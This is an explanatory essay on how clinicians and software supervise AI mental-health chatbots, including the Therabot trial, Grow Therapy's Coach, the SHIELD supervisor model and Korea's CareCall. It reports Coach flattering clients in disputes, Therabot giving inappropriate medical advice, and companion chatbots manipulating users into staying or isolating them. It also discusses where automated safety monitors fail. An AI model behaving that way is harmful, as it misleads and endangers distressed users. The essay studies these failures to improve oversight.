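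Access to care is the hardest problem for supporters of bans on AI therapy. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and a ban does not add any. Some people who would have used a specialised app will see a clinician instead, but others will use a general chatbot or get no help. Whether the bans do more good than harm depends largely on the size of each group, and the case for them so far rests more on individual tragedies than on any such comparison.

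### A chatbot that nobody calls a therapist

Most of these laws would probably not apply to the divorced woman's conversation, because she was using a general chatbot to write a job application and nobody had advertised it to her as therapy.

Illinois law comes closest, because it defines therapy to include any service to improve a person's mental health, and the chatbot offered comfort to someone in distress. A regulator could argue that a company whose product regularly does this is providing therapy without a licensed professional. The company would answer that it provides a general writing and information tool, and that the exception for self-help resources covers anything that does not claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether a conversation counts as a self-help resource, but the company's argument is probably stronger.

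In Nevada, the company could argue that it had not "specifically programmed" the chatbot to provide care. That defence gets weaker as companies train their models to handle emotional conversations and have clinicians advise on the replies. Vermont's definition of a mental health service is narrower. The service must involve both therapeutic communication and therapeutic decisions, such as a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, so a few kind sentences and a crisis number would be unlikely to qualify.

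One part of Colorado's law does cover general chatbots, but it only restricts claims about them. Nobody may use language in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs to imply that the system is equivalent to a licensed psychotherapist, or that what users type is as confidential as therapy. Because outputs are included, a company could be in breach if its chatbot told the woman "this is just between us, like with any therapist", even if all its advertising was careful. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes how some of the separate state laws on companion chatbots also restrict false claims about licensed services.

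These rules can stop a chatbot from lying about its qualifications, but they would not have involved a clinician in the woman's conversation. A reply that might have hurt her, such as agreeing that her children would be better off without her, contains no claim to be a therapist.

States can also pursue the makers of general chatbots under consumer protection laws, which apply to a business whether or not anyone calls its product therapy. In October 2026, eight states used these laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). Such a suit makes the company answerable for the product, but it doesn't make any individual clinician answerable for the conversation.

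If the woman has a therapist, the therapist could still help. The Illinois Act doesn't stop the therapist from asking whether a client talks to a chatbot, or from reading a conversation the client brings to a session. But she has to be careful about making the chatbot part of the treatment. A cautious therapist might decide it is safest not to raise the subject, and then the one person trained to judge the conversation would never hear about it.

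## The Therabot trial, where staff read every message

Clinicians can judge only the conversations they see, and the simplest way to make sure they see them all is to have staff read every message. Researchers at Dartmouth College did this in a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness. Their figures give a rough idea of how much reading this takes and how often staff find a reason to step in.

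### The trial and its results

Therabot is a language model that the Dartmouth team trained on therapy dialogues written by its experts and based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It generates its replies, whereas older therapy chatbots mostly followed scripts.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used online advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. People on the waiting list had no access to Therabot during those eight weeks but could seek other treatment.

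After four weeks, average scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. A fall of five points or more counts as clinically meaningful. An effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and by a common rule of thumb 0.8 or more is large. The four-week effect sizes were 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight, though the plausible range for the second was wide, from 0.26 to 1.37.

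Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist and the trial's senior author, gives an effect size of 0.90 for depression in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a set of slides for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That figure depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the 3.5-point gap by the spread in how much individuals changed, about 6 points, gives roughly 0.6.

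A waiting list is also a weak comparison. In *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a Medscape news report, Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who had no part in the study, wondered whether some of the difference came from the disappointment of having to wait.

### How the readers worked

The investigators and trained clinicians examined all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. In an interview on the podcast Depresh Mode (*Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025), Jacobson said the team monitored every message to and from Therabot in "near real-time". For the first half of the trial, he read nearly all of them himself and didn't get much sleep. Software also screened the messages for signs of a crisis.

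Staff checked the messages for signs that a participant was in danger and for replies that Therabot should not have given. They contacted participants directly 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice.

Heinz and colleagues report that participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so the group sent roughly 27,000. This gives the following approximate rates.

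| Why staff stepped in | Times | Per 100 people given Therabot | Per message from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | 15 | 14 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Inappropriate reply | 13 | 12 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Either | 28 | 26 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rates per person are averages, and one participant may have needed several interventions. The rates per message are even rougher, because the message count may not cover the same period as the staff's count of interventions. The message count seems to cover more than the first four weeks, since at least one participant used the app on 60 days.

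If Therabot sent about one reply per message, the staff read some 54,000 messages in all, or nearly 2,000 for each time they stepped in. Staff reading that many uneventful messages could easily start skimming. But the rate of interventions per user was high enough that a clinic with 1,000 similar users could expect to step in about 260 times over a similar period.

The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, which Veeva reproduces. The fifteen safety interventions therefore involved people who had already passed some screening, and an app open to everyone might need more.

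### Reading before or after the reply is sent

Both approving replies in advance and reading them soon afterwards put a human in the loop, but they prevent different harms.

If staff must approve each reply before it is sent, they can stop a bad one, but the user has to wait. Forty minutes of silence after a remark like the divorced woman's could also do some damage.

If a clinician reads the chatbot's messages after they are sent, the user gets an answer at once, but the clinician can only limit the harm from a bad one. How much depends on how quickly the harm follows. If a chatbot tells a user to halve his dose of an antidepressant, a phone call the next morning may well reach him before he has done it, or before it has had much effect. If the chatbot had agreed with the woman that her children would manage better without her, a call by then might have been too late.

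Having staff approve each reply before it was sent would have made little difference to the 15 safety interventions, because the warning sign was usually something the participant had written, which staff could see equally early without advance approval. Responding in time depends on whether someone is awake to read the message and can reach the person. Advance approval could have stopped at most the 13 inappropriate replies, a little under half of the problems on which staff acted.

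The timing of review could also decide whether a service is legal. Valley News (2026) describes Vermont's new law as requiring a professional to review AI-generated advice before it reaches a patient, although the law's text does not specify when the review must happen. If Valley News's interpretation is right, a Vermont clinic could not use Therabot's method outside an approved study.

### What the trial shows about supervision

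The trial did not measure how much the staff's reading helped, because everyone who had Therabot also had staff reading their messages, and people on the waiting list had neither. To measure this, the researchers would have had to compare Therabot with full reading against Therabot with less reading or none, which an ethics board might reasonably have refused in a first trial.

Staff probably contributed little to the average improvement in symptoms, since they contacted participants only 28 times. Their effect on safety is much harder to guess. Without a call, some of the 15 participants might have been fine, and one might have died. The counts also include only the problems that staff noticed and acted on, and there may have been others. To estimate how many the staff missed, a second team would have to independently reread a sample of the conversations.

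So the results apply to a supervised chatbot. Appelbaum warned against concluding from them that clinicians can simply turn patients over to chatbots, adding that "that is not what happened". Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the paper's first author, also says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that no such system is ready to run on its own.

A podcast listener asked Jacobson how Therabot could solve the shortage of clinicians if it needs clinical oversight. He replied that as evidence of safety builds up, software would flag the messages that need a human, and staff would stop reading the rest.

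This plan is sensible, and reading every message helps prepare for it. The researchers could run their crisis detector over the trial's conversations and count how many of the 28 problems it would have flagged. It would probably catch a larger share of the 15 safety concerns than of the 13 inappropriate replies, because confident medical advice can contain no crisis language. A service whose staff read only flagged messages would need a second detector for the chatbot's own mistakes.

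Deciding when there is enough evidence to stop reading every message is harder. Even if none of the 106 people in the Therabot group came to serious harm, by a standard rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or nearly 30,000 people in a million users. Jacobson said the trial was too small to justify a release and wanted a larger one first.

But reading every message for a million users looks impractical. At ten seconds a message, the trial's 54,000 messages would take about 150 hours to read. At the same rate, a million users would need about 4,400 full-time readers over eight weeks, not counting the extra staff needed to cover nights, breaks and phone calls. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale.

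### Trials in which staff read less

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed studies of 21 generative chatbots for mental health and rated Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous. Most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Among the exceptions, trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and moderators reviewed flagged content on Clare and Emohaa.

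The most useful comparison for workload is a pilot by Spring Health, a mental health company. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave the company's prototype chatbot to 125 adults for two weeks in late 2025, as they report in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. Software that the team had set to be oversensitive checked every conversation for signs of harm to the user or others. A clinician reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the user.

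The software flagged ten people, or 8 per cent of the group, so the clinicians had ten transcripts to review, compared with the Therabot team's tens of thousands of messages. The clinicians decided that none of the ten needed a call. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, and the reasons included fear of death during a panic attack and feeling like a burden. The divorced woman's message was close to feeling like a burden, so a similar system might well have brought it to a clinician, who might equally have decided not to call.

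Spring Health's pilot doesn't establish that it achieved the same safety with much less work, because the pilot was shorter and had no comparison group. It also excluded anyone who had reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so there was less for the software to find. The ten false alarms show that the software erred toward raising alarms, but not what it missed.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot with even lighter oversight, which added a chatbot to group therapy for students. Therapists could read the exchanges and checked in with the students periodically, and the system was supposed to alert them to any mention of self-harm or abuse. It sent no alerts, which could mean that the students were safe or that the detector failed. Only someone who had read the conversations could tell which.

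### The accountability that research brings

The staff who read the Therabot messages also worked within a system that holds researchers to account. An ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) has to approve the protocol for a university study of this kind before anyone can enrol. The protocol sets out who may take part, what will happen to them and what staff will do in an emergency. Researchers generally need the board's permission to change it. They must also report serious unexpected problems, and the board can suspend the study. A named principal investigator is responsible for the whole team's conduct.

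Ethics board review differs from a clinician's licence mainly in timing. A licensing board usually acts after someone complains, whereas an ethics board can demand a better emergency plan before a trial begins. Companies can go through the same process, and Spring Health had an independent board approve its pilot.

Ethics boards depend largely on what investigators tell them. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the chatbot studies they reviewed defined an adverse event, the usual term for a harm or setback during a trial. They count Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says the same trial had none. If researchers cannot agree on whether the trial's 13 corrections belong in a safety report, a board may never hear about similar corrections in later trials.

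Much of this accountability ends when a company sells the chatbot. Customers are not research participants, so no ethics board has authority over their conversations, and there is no approved protocol or principal investigator. The company could change the model overnight, or dismiss the staff who read messages, without asking an outside board.

Reports of harm are a partial exception. If the FDA regulates a chatbot as a medical device, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. A company that sells its chatbot as a general wellness app usually avoids that duty, although it can still be sued.

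In his slides, Jacobson proposes rules that would keep some of the protections of research once a chatbot is sold. The FDA would approve purpose-built chatbots that have human oversight, a record of what happened, monitoring after release and controls on changes to the model. He also wants the agency to assess the organisation behind a chatbot, because a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. He opposes requiring a prescription because he thinks it would preserve the shortage of care. He says outright bans like the one in Illinois suppress academic work but don't restrict unregulated companion chatbots.

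Therabot itself may never come under such rules. In April 2025 Jacobson told a student newspaper that he planned a trial against human therapists and then an application for FDA clearance (The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025)). By August 2026 Heinz doubted that the FDA would ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that don't change. Therabot was still available only in approved studies. But the two men have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to release it eventually under "clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes", according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). After a release, they would have a financial as well as a scientific reason to have staff read fewer messages, and no ethics board would decide whether they had cut back too soon.

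Researchers also have to plan for the end of a study. Heinz told Valley News that some participants had bonded with Therabot and seemed disappointed when the trial finished. According to Heinz, every study the team runs closes with a formal hand-off. A company that shuts down a chatbot might only send its users an email.

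## Grow Therapy's AI coach, where clinicians review a selection

The Therabot team could read every message because the chatbot had only 106 users. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects clients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, offers a chatbot called Coach for use between therapy sessions. Nearly 80,000 clients used Coach in its first five months, according to *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026).

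In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (September 2026), Scult, Havlik and colleagues described how the company had supervised 352,649 of these conversations over about ten months. Clinicians read only some of them. The researchers argue that this is cheaper than reading everything and may also be safer, because people who read hundreds of uneventful conversations stop noticing the bad ones. If they are right, the Therabot team's method would be a mistake at this scale even for a company that could afford it.

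### Three layers of oversight

Clinicians do much of their work on the coach before a client opens the app. Licensed psychologists wrote the instructions for the model to act as a coach. The coach can help a client practise skills from cognitive behavioural therapy and similar treatments, prepare for the next session or think through a quarrel. It is not supposed to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through traumatic memories or handle a crisis.

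The team tests each new version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he has been taking more of a prescribed drug than he should. A separate language model grades the results against the clinicians' criteria, and the team checks a sample of its grades against human ones. Versions that pass go to some real clients, so the team can compare them with the version already in use. An outside security firm also tries to trick Coach into breaking its rules.

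The second layer operates during the conversation. Two models receive each client message at the same time. One writes Coach's reply, and the other checks the message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency.

The third layer is quality control. Another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and then psychologists and clinical social workers read a selection. They give priority to conversations where the safety model intervened. They also read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest. Their findings lead to changes in Coach's instructions, the safety model's thresholds or the scoring.

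This is a clear case of a human on the loop. No clinician approves the replies, and Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, states that nobody reads the conversations live.

The second layer's safety model looks for danger in what the client writes, while Coach's own replies are scored in the third layer. The second layer is therefore unlikely to catch harmful advice that Coach gives to a client who seems calm. In the Therabot trial, nearly half of the problems staff acted on were bad replies from the chatbot.

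### One message, from the client to the therapist

Suppose the divorced woman is a Grow client, and at 1:30 a.m. she tells Coach that her children would manage better without her.

The safety model first assesses how serious this is, based on context and not just keywords. If it finds a lower level of concern, Coach asks whether she is safe, suggests people or services that could help, and continues the conversation. If it finds signs of active suicidal thinking, the conversation stops, her screen shows the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and an alert goes to her therapist's online portal. Coach stays off until the therapist reviews the flagged message and decides to restore access.

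The therapist is probably asleep, and because the alert appears on her dashboard, she may not see it until she logs in the next morning, or on Monday if this is a Friday night. Until then, the woman has a phone number to call but can't use Coach. Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app*, a help page for clients, warns that Coach is not a crisis tool and that nobody monitors it in real time. But people don't always know that they are about to have a crisis, and this woman had only sat down to write a job application.

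Stopping the conversation prevents Coach from saying something harmful when a client may be in crisis. It could also feel like a punishment for being honest, especially after a false alarm. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, interviewed Lilly Payne, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder and typed the word "suicide" into an older chatbot called Woebot. Payne was afraid of having suicidal thoughts in the future and did not want to die, but Woebot responded as if there were an emergency. After a response like that, a client may word her next message more carefully, or take it to a general chatbot, where her therapist will not see it. Scult and colleagues accept that clients could switch, but say, without giving figures, that in their experience clients understand the advantages of a supervised tool.

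Clients can also put Coach in private mode, which hides a conversation from the therapist except for messages that the safety model flags. This is a reasonable concession to privacy, and some clients might not use Coach without it. But it makes a mistake by the safety model more serious, because the therapist can't see a worrying remark that the model missed, which she might otherwise have noticed while preparing for the next session.

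### What the reviewers found

Reviewers noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending clients with panic symptoms to crisis services. (Fear of death during a panic attack also set off a false alarm in Spring Health's pilot.) The team adjusted the thresholds and reports fewer needless interruptions, with no loss in detecting real danger.

They also found that Coach flattered clients who were in conflict with someone. It agreed with their descriptions of the other person and didn't help them consider their own part in the dispute. This happened partly because the client's account of the quarrel built up in Coach's memory over many turns, and its replies increasingly matched the client's feelings. The team reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could draw on, and its scores for flattery improved.

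The second discovery is more impressive because someone checking replies one at a time could easily have missed the flattery. Each reply might look kind and sensible by itself. The remedy, a shorter memory, may make the coach forget things the client would want it to remember. The paper gives no numbers for either improvement, so it is hard to know how large each was.

The paper gives a rough figure for how well the automated scoring works. Human reviewers judged conversations that the software had flagged as low quality to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones, so the scoring is clearly better than picking conversations at random. The share of poor conversations it finds depends on how many it flags, which the paper does not report.

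For example, suppose that the software flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and that 20 of those are poor. If the unflagged conversations are poor at a quarter of that rate, 45 of the other 900 would be poor. A team that read every flagged conversation would find 20 of the 65 poor ones, or 31 per cent. The underlying rate of poor conversations does not affect this percentage. If the software flags a share *f* of all conversations, the team would find 4*f* / (1 + 3*f*) of the poor ones.

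| Share of conversations flagged | Conversations to read | Share of poor conversations found | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17,600 | 17% | 2,900 hours |
| 10% | 35,300 | 31% | 5,900 hours |
| 20% | 70,500 | 50% | 11,800 hours |
| 50% | 176,300 | 80% | 29,400 hours |
| 100% | 352,600 | 100% | 58,800 hours |

These figures assume that readers recognise every poor conversation and that the fourfold difference holds at every threshold. The software would probably do better than this on the few conversations it scores lowest. Poor conversations are also not necessarily dangerous, and dangerous ones may be easier to spot. Still, the calculation suggests that if the software flags fewer than a fifth of all conversations, it passes most of the poor ones.

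Scult and colleagues also report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9 per cent of conversations, and that 64.9 per cent ended with the client more motivated or more ready to act. A language model made both judgements, and there was no comparison group. Flattery might also raise these numbers, since people often cheer up when someone agrees with them.

### Whether people can stay alert

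The argument against reading everything depends on research into vigilance. This research began during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

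*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Some thought tired observers became worse at telling real signals from false ones. Others thought observers could still tell them apart but became more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Klein and Feltmate find some evidence for both explanations, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still consider the cause an open question.

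The distinction could matter to a company that employs reviewers. Reviewers who can no longer see what is wrong with a conversation need a rest, but clearer rules about what to report might help more if they see the problem and hesitate to report it.

Scult and colleagues cite only Mackworth's work for the claim that people cannot watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Newer evidence is less discouraging. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The cancers were rare, found in fewer than one woman in a hundred. After examining 200 women's mammograms, usually over more than two hours without a proper break, the experts detected cancer as well as they had at the start. They also got better at avoiding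 false alarms, and the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent.

A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss did find that cancer detection declined by about 5 per cent over the first hundred cases. In an airport study, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

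Reading a conversation with Coach seems closer to reading a mammogram than to watching a clock hand. The text stays in place, the reader sets her own pace, and almost every conversation gives her something to judge, even if only whether Coach was too quick to agree. But screening experts have years of training in recognising tumours, and two of them examine each woman's mammograms. Nobody has yet shown that clinicians could read transcripts all day and stay as sharp, though the vigilance research does not show that they would fail.

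A different problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. Scult and colleagues say that their approach reduces it, but offer no evidence. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that shows how the bias might arise when people approve every reply. Four psychologists checked a chatbot's suggested replies to an actor playing a stressed student. They often approved replies to calmer messages unchanged, but frequently rewrote replies to highly stressed ones. They could also override the software's ratings of the student's stress, but never did.

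This could be automation bias, or the ratings and the approved replies could have been good. To find out, the researchers would have had to deliberately include some wrong ones. The rewriting is mildly encouraging, because it suggests the psychologists paid more attention when more was at stake.

Reviewing a selection does not get rid of automation bias. If Grow's reviewers can see the software's low score before they judge a conversation, the score may influence them and make the fourfold difference look larger than it is. The paper does not report whether the team hid the scores. Therapists may be even more exposed to this bias, because one who has come to trust the alerts could take a dashboard with no alerts as a sign that all her clients are fine.

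### Cost or attention

Reviewing all 352,649 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 58,800 hours. A full-time clinician works roughly 1,500 hours in ten months, so the company would need about 39.

Thirty-nine is a plausible number for a company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $3.3 million for the ten months, or a little over $9 a conversation. That is a lot to spend on a feature that clients get at no extra charge, but it is possible.

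Ten minutes per conversation may also be too long. In its April launch announcement, Grow Therapy (2026) counted more than 800,000 messages since testing began in December 2025. If only a quarter of the 352,649 conversations had taken place by then, those conversations averaged about nine messages each, or eighteen if the company counted only the clients' messages. At ten seconds a message, a clinician would need at most three minutes to read an average conversation, and a dozen clinicians could do the work. They would need longer for difficult cases and for writing up what they found.

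The company could also ask treating therapists to do the reading, since they know their clients and can already open any conversation that is not in private mode. More than half of the network's clinicians have at least one client who uses Coach. Divided among 12,500 therapists, the full 58,800 hours comes to less than half an hour a month each. But this would add work for people who are often busy and might not be paid for it.

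So for Coach, cost looks like a larger obstacle than attention. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each conversation would read 48 in an eight-hour day, and would surely tire. But the company could give her shorter shifts and feedback, both of which fit Mackworth's findings. It could also add test conversations with known faults, much as airports add simulated weapons to baggage scans, and measure how many she catches. Software could still sort the conversations so that clinicians read the most worrying ones first and the routine ones when they had time.

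A service with a thousand times as many conversations would need about 39,000 clinicians working at the same pace, which would be unaffordable however well it planned their shifts. These estimates also leave out the cost of covering nights.

### Missed crises and other missing numbers

Scult and colleagues do not report how many crises the safety model missed, which is the most important number for judging this system. They also leave out how many alerts the model sent, how many of those were false, what share of conversations clinicians read, how quickly therapists responded and whether any client came to harm.

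Grow claimed in its launch announcement that the safety system had "correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns in relevant conversations" that reviewers had checked. This could mean that the system caught 99% of real concerns. It could also mean that 99% of its alerts were justified, which would not show how many concerns it missed. The announcement does not define "relevant conversations", and the figure does not appear in the September paper.

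A random sample of unflagged conversations is the right way to look for missed crises, but it has to be very large. If clinicians read 3,000 of them and found no missed crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand. Across 352,649 conversations, that would be around 350 missed crises. To rule out a rate as high as one in ten thousand with the same confidence, they would have to read about 30,000 and again find none.

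The company's descriptions of how often people read Coach conversations are hard to reconcile. Ramotar and colleagues say that the clinical team reviews "a portion of all interactions". According to the help page for therapists, a small team may read messages "on rare occasions" to check quality and compliance. Scult and colleagues sensibly advise mental health professionals to ask the makers of any such tool how often people review its conversations, but they do not report this for Coach in their paper.

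All five authors disclose ties to the company. Three work for it, including Matthew Scult. Of the two at Stanford, Ethan Goh advises the company and John Havlik collaborates with it on research. In June 2026, Grow Therapy (2026) also announced a research partnership with Stanford on safety standards for AI in mental health. These ties don't mean the findings are wrong. Company staff are often the only people who can see the data, and the paper describes faults in the product. But the authors chose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check the ones they left out.

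### What a therapist owes after an alert

Once the alert reaches the dashboard, any follow-up depends on the therapist. Grow Therapy's *Clinical Risk Consultation Request*, a guidance page for its clinicians, describes the alert as "an opportunity to follow up with your client directly". The therapist might go through a standard suicide risk questionnaire, update the client's safety plan or consider whether the client needs more intensive care. The page sets no deadline for any of this.

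Therapists in Grow Therapy's network are independent contractors and keep full responsibility for clinical decisions, including decisions about safety. They can ask the company's clinical risk team for advice, but an answer usually takes one or two business days, and the team doesn't handle crises. One notice said the service would close from 23 December to 5 January.

Grow Therapy's *Grow Provider Standards* calls a reply to ordinary messages within 24 hours "an understandable expectation from clients". Talkspace, another online therapy company, is somewhat firmer about emergencies. Its *Responding to a Clinical Crisis* tells therapists who become aware of a risk to respond promptly and assess how severe and immediate it is.

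Like a therapist whose client has left a worrying voicemail, a therapist who has read the alert knows about a specific danger to someone in her care. A reasonably careful therapist would not wait for next week's session. At the least, she should read the messages around the flagged one and try to reach the client that day. If the client does not answer and the danger seems imminent, Grow's guidance suggests getting in touch with the emergency contact and then, if necessary, asking local services to check on the client. The therapist should also record what she did. She can wait to decide whether to turn Coach back on until she knows that the client is safe.

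Her duty is less clear if she has not seen the alert. She could argue that nobody can watch a dashboard all night. A lawyer for the client's family could reply that she knew about the alerts and should have checked them every working day, or arranged for a colleague to do so while she was on holiday. Her duty is even less clear for conversations that raised no alert. Because she can read them, someone may argue after a death that she should have. A duty to read everything would be demanding and might lead cautious therapists to turn Coach off for all their clients, which the company allows.

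A therapist's responsibility depends partly on whether she chose to use the tool. If she recommends Coach to a client, she has made that choice, and she should first consult Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub*, which lists active psychosis and severe crisis among the reasons not to use it. But therapists can also restrict access for clients who already have it, which suggests that some clients start using Coach without their therapist deciding they should. In those cases the therapist's responsibility comes from not having turned it off, which is a weaker basis for blame than recommending it.

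The company accepts much less responsibility in its contracts. Grow Therapy's *Terms of Service* (2026) state that the company does not practise any licensed profession and that people use its services at their own risk. They limit its total liability to $200 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A court might refuse to enforce that limit after a death, and the terms cannot stop a regulator from acting. Still, the company decides what triggers an alert, where it appears and whether anyone is on duty at night. This arrangement is close to a moral crumple zone, because the therapist controls none of these things but is the one who could lose her licence.

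The company could reduce the problem by sending urgent alerts to her phone and passing them to an on-call clinician if she did not respond within, say, 30 minutes. It would then have to employ people at night and accept some responsibility for what they did.

Grow Therapy supplies therapists with a script for introducing the app, which includes the warning that nobody monitors messages in real time. Before any alert arrives, the therapist could also tell clients how often she checks her dashboard and whom to call at night. The company does not offer Coach in Illinois, Maine or Nevada.

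### Software that supervises other software

When people cannot read everything, they can use another model to do it, and Grow's safety model is one example. Grow has published no error rates for that model, so a published experiment gives a better idea of how well supervising models work.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents a supervisor called SHIELD, an ordinary language model instructed to check a companion chatbot's conversations for five kinds of harmful behavior by the chatbot: encouraging emotional over-attachment, violating consent or boundaries, taking part in role-play involving abuse or crime, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging contact with other people. When SHIELD finds one, it shows the user a warning but does not alert another person.

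The researchers wrote 100 test prompts with the help of language models and gave them to five chatbots. A clinician on the team judged 64 of the 498 resulting conversations (12.9 per cent) to be concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64, leaving 5.2 per cent of all conversations both concerning and without a warning. It also intervened wrongly in 22 of the 433 acceptable conversations for which it gave a result.

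SHIELD caught 59 per cent of the bad conversations (its sensitivity) and left alone 95 per cent of the good ones (its specificity). The results depended heavily on the instructions and the model. With the shortest instructions, sensitivity fell to 30 per cent. With Llama Guard 4, a model made for filtering unsafe content, SHIELD caught none of the bad conversations.

A specificity of 95 per cent would cause problems in a large service where concerning conversations are rare. If one conversation in a hundred were concerning, about nine in ten of SHIELD's warnings would be false. Over a period like the one in the Grow paper, SHIELD would interrupt nearly 18,000 acceptable conversations and miss about 1,400 of the 3,500 concerning ones. The newest models would probably do better than those in the test, which ended in August 2025.

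The test was also artificial. Each conversation had only one round, and one person judged them all. Over-attachment and isolation usually develop over weeks, so a system that checks one exchange at a time could miss them, just as a reader of single replies could miss Coach's flattery. SHIELD would be useful to a service like Grow's mainly because it examines both the chatbot's messages and the user's, which would help close the gap in the second layer.

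Researchers at TU Dresden have proposed using a second AI to monitor users over a longer period. According to the university's press release, *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025), they want chatbots that remember past conversations to be linked to a separate "Guardian Angel" or "Good Samaritan" AI, which would watch for dangerous patterns, warn the user and point out sources of help. The press release reports no tests of this system.

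The Dresden researchers want their guardian to be independent, which SHIELD and Grow's safety model do not have to be. Independence matters most for companion chatbots. Ben-Zion and colleagues expect many companies to resist a supervisor that interferes with keeping users engaged, and think regulation may be necessary. Someone would still have to pay for an independent guardian and set its thresholds. It would also need access to months of intimate conversations, so users would have to trust a second organisation with them. If it ran on the same model as the chatbot, it might well miss the same things.

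Despite its name, a guardian AI cannot hold a guardian role in the sense used here, because it is not a person or group. If it failed to notice that the woman was in danger, her family would have to ask who chose it, who tested it and who was supposed to respond to its warnings. Grow can at least answer the last question, because its warnings go to a named therapist who knows the client. The Dresden guardian, as described, would warn only the user.

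## CareCall in South Korea, where welfare workers follow up AI phone calls

Many South Korean local governments use CLOVA CareCall, a chatbot from the internet company Naver that telephones people who live alone. Its warnings go to welfare staff, some of whom can visit the person at home the same day, whereas Grow Therapy's alerts go to a therapist who may be asleep and will probably never make a home visit.

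Around 42 per cent of South Korean households consist of one person, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Officials worry especially about lonely deaths, in which someone with little social contact dies alone, sometimes days before anyone notices. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) explains that a national law on preventing such deaths prompted Naver to develop CareCall.

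### Who gets the calls and what staff see

CareCall typically phones each person once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes in a female voice. It runs on a language model, so the conversation can range from sleep to paper crafts. Software then rates the person's meals, sleep, general health, exercise and trips outside as positive, negative or unknown. It also raises an alert if the person mentions an emergency symptom such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. Staff see the ratings and alerts on a web dashboard, where they can also play the call recording.

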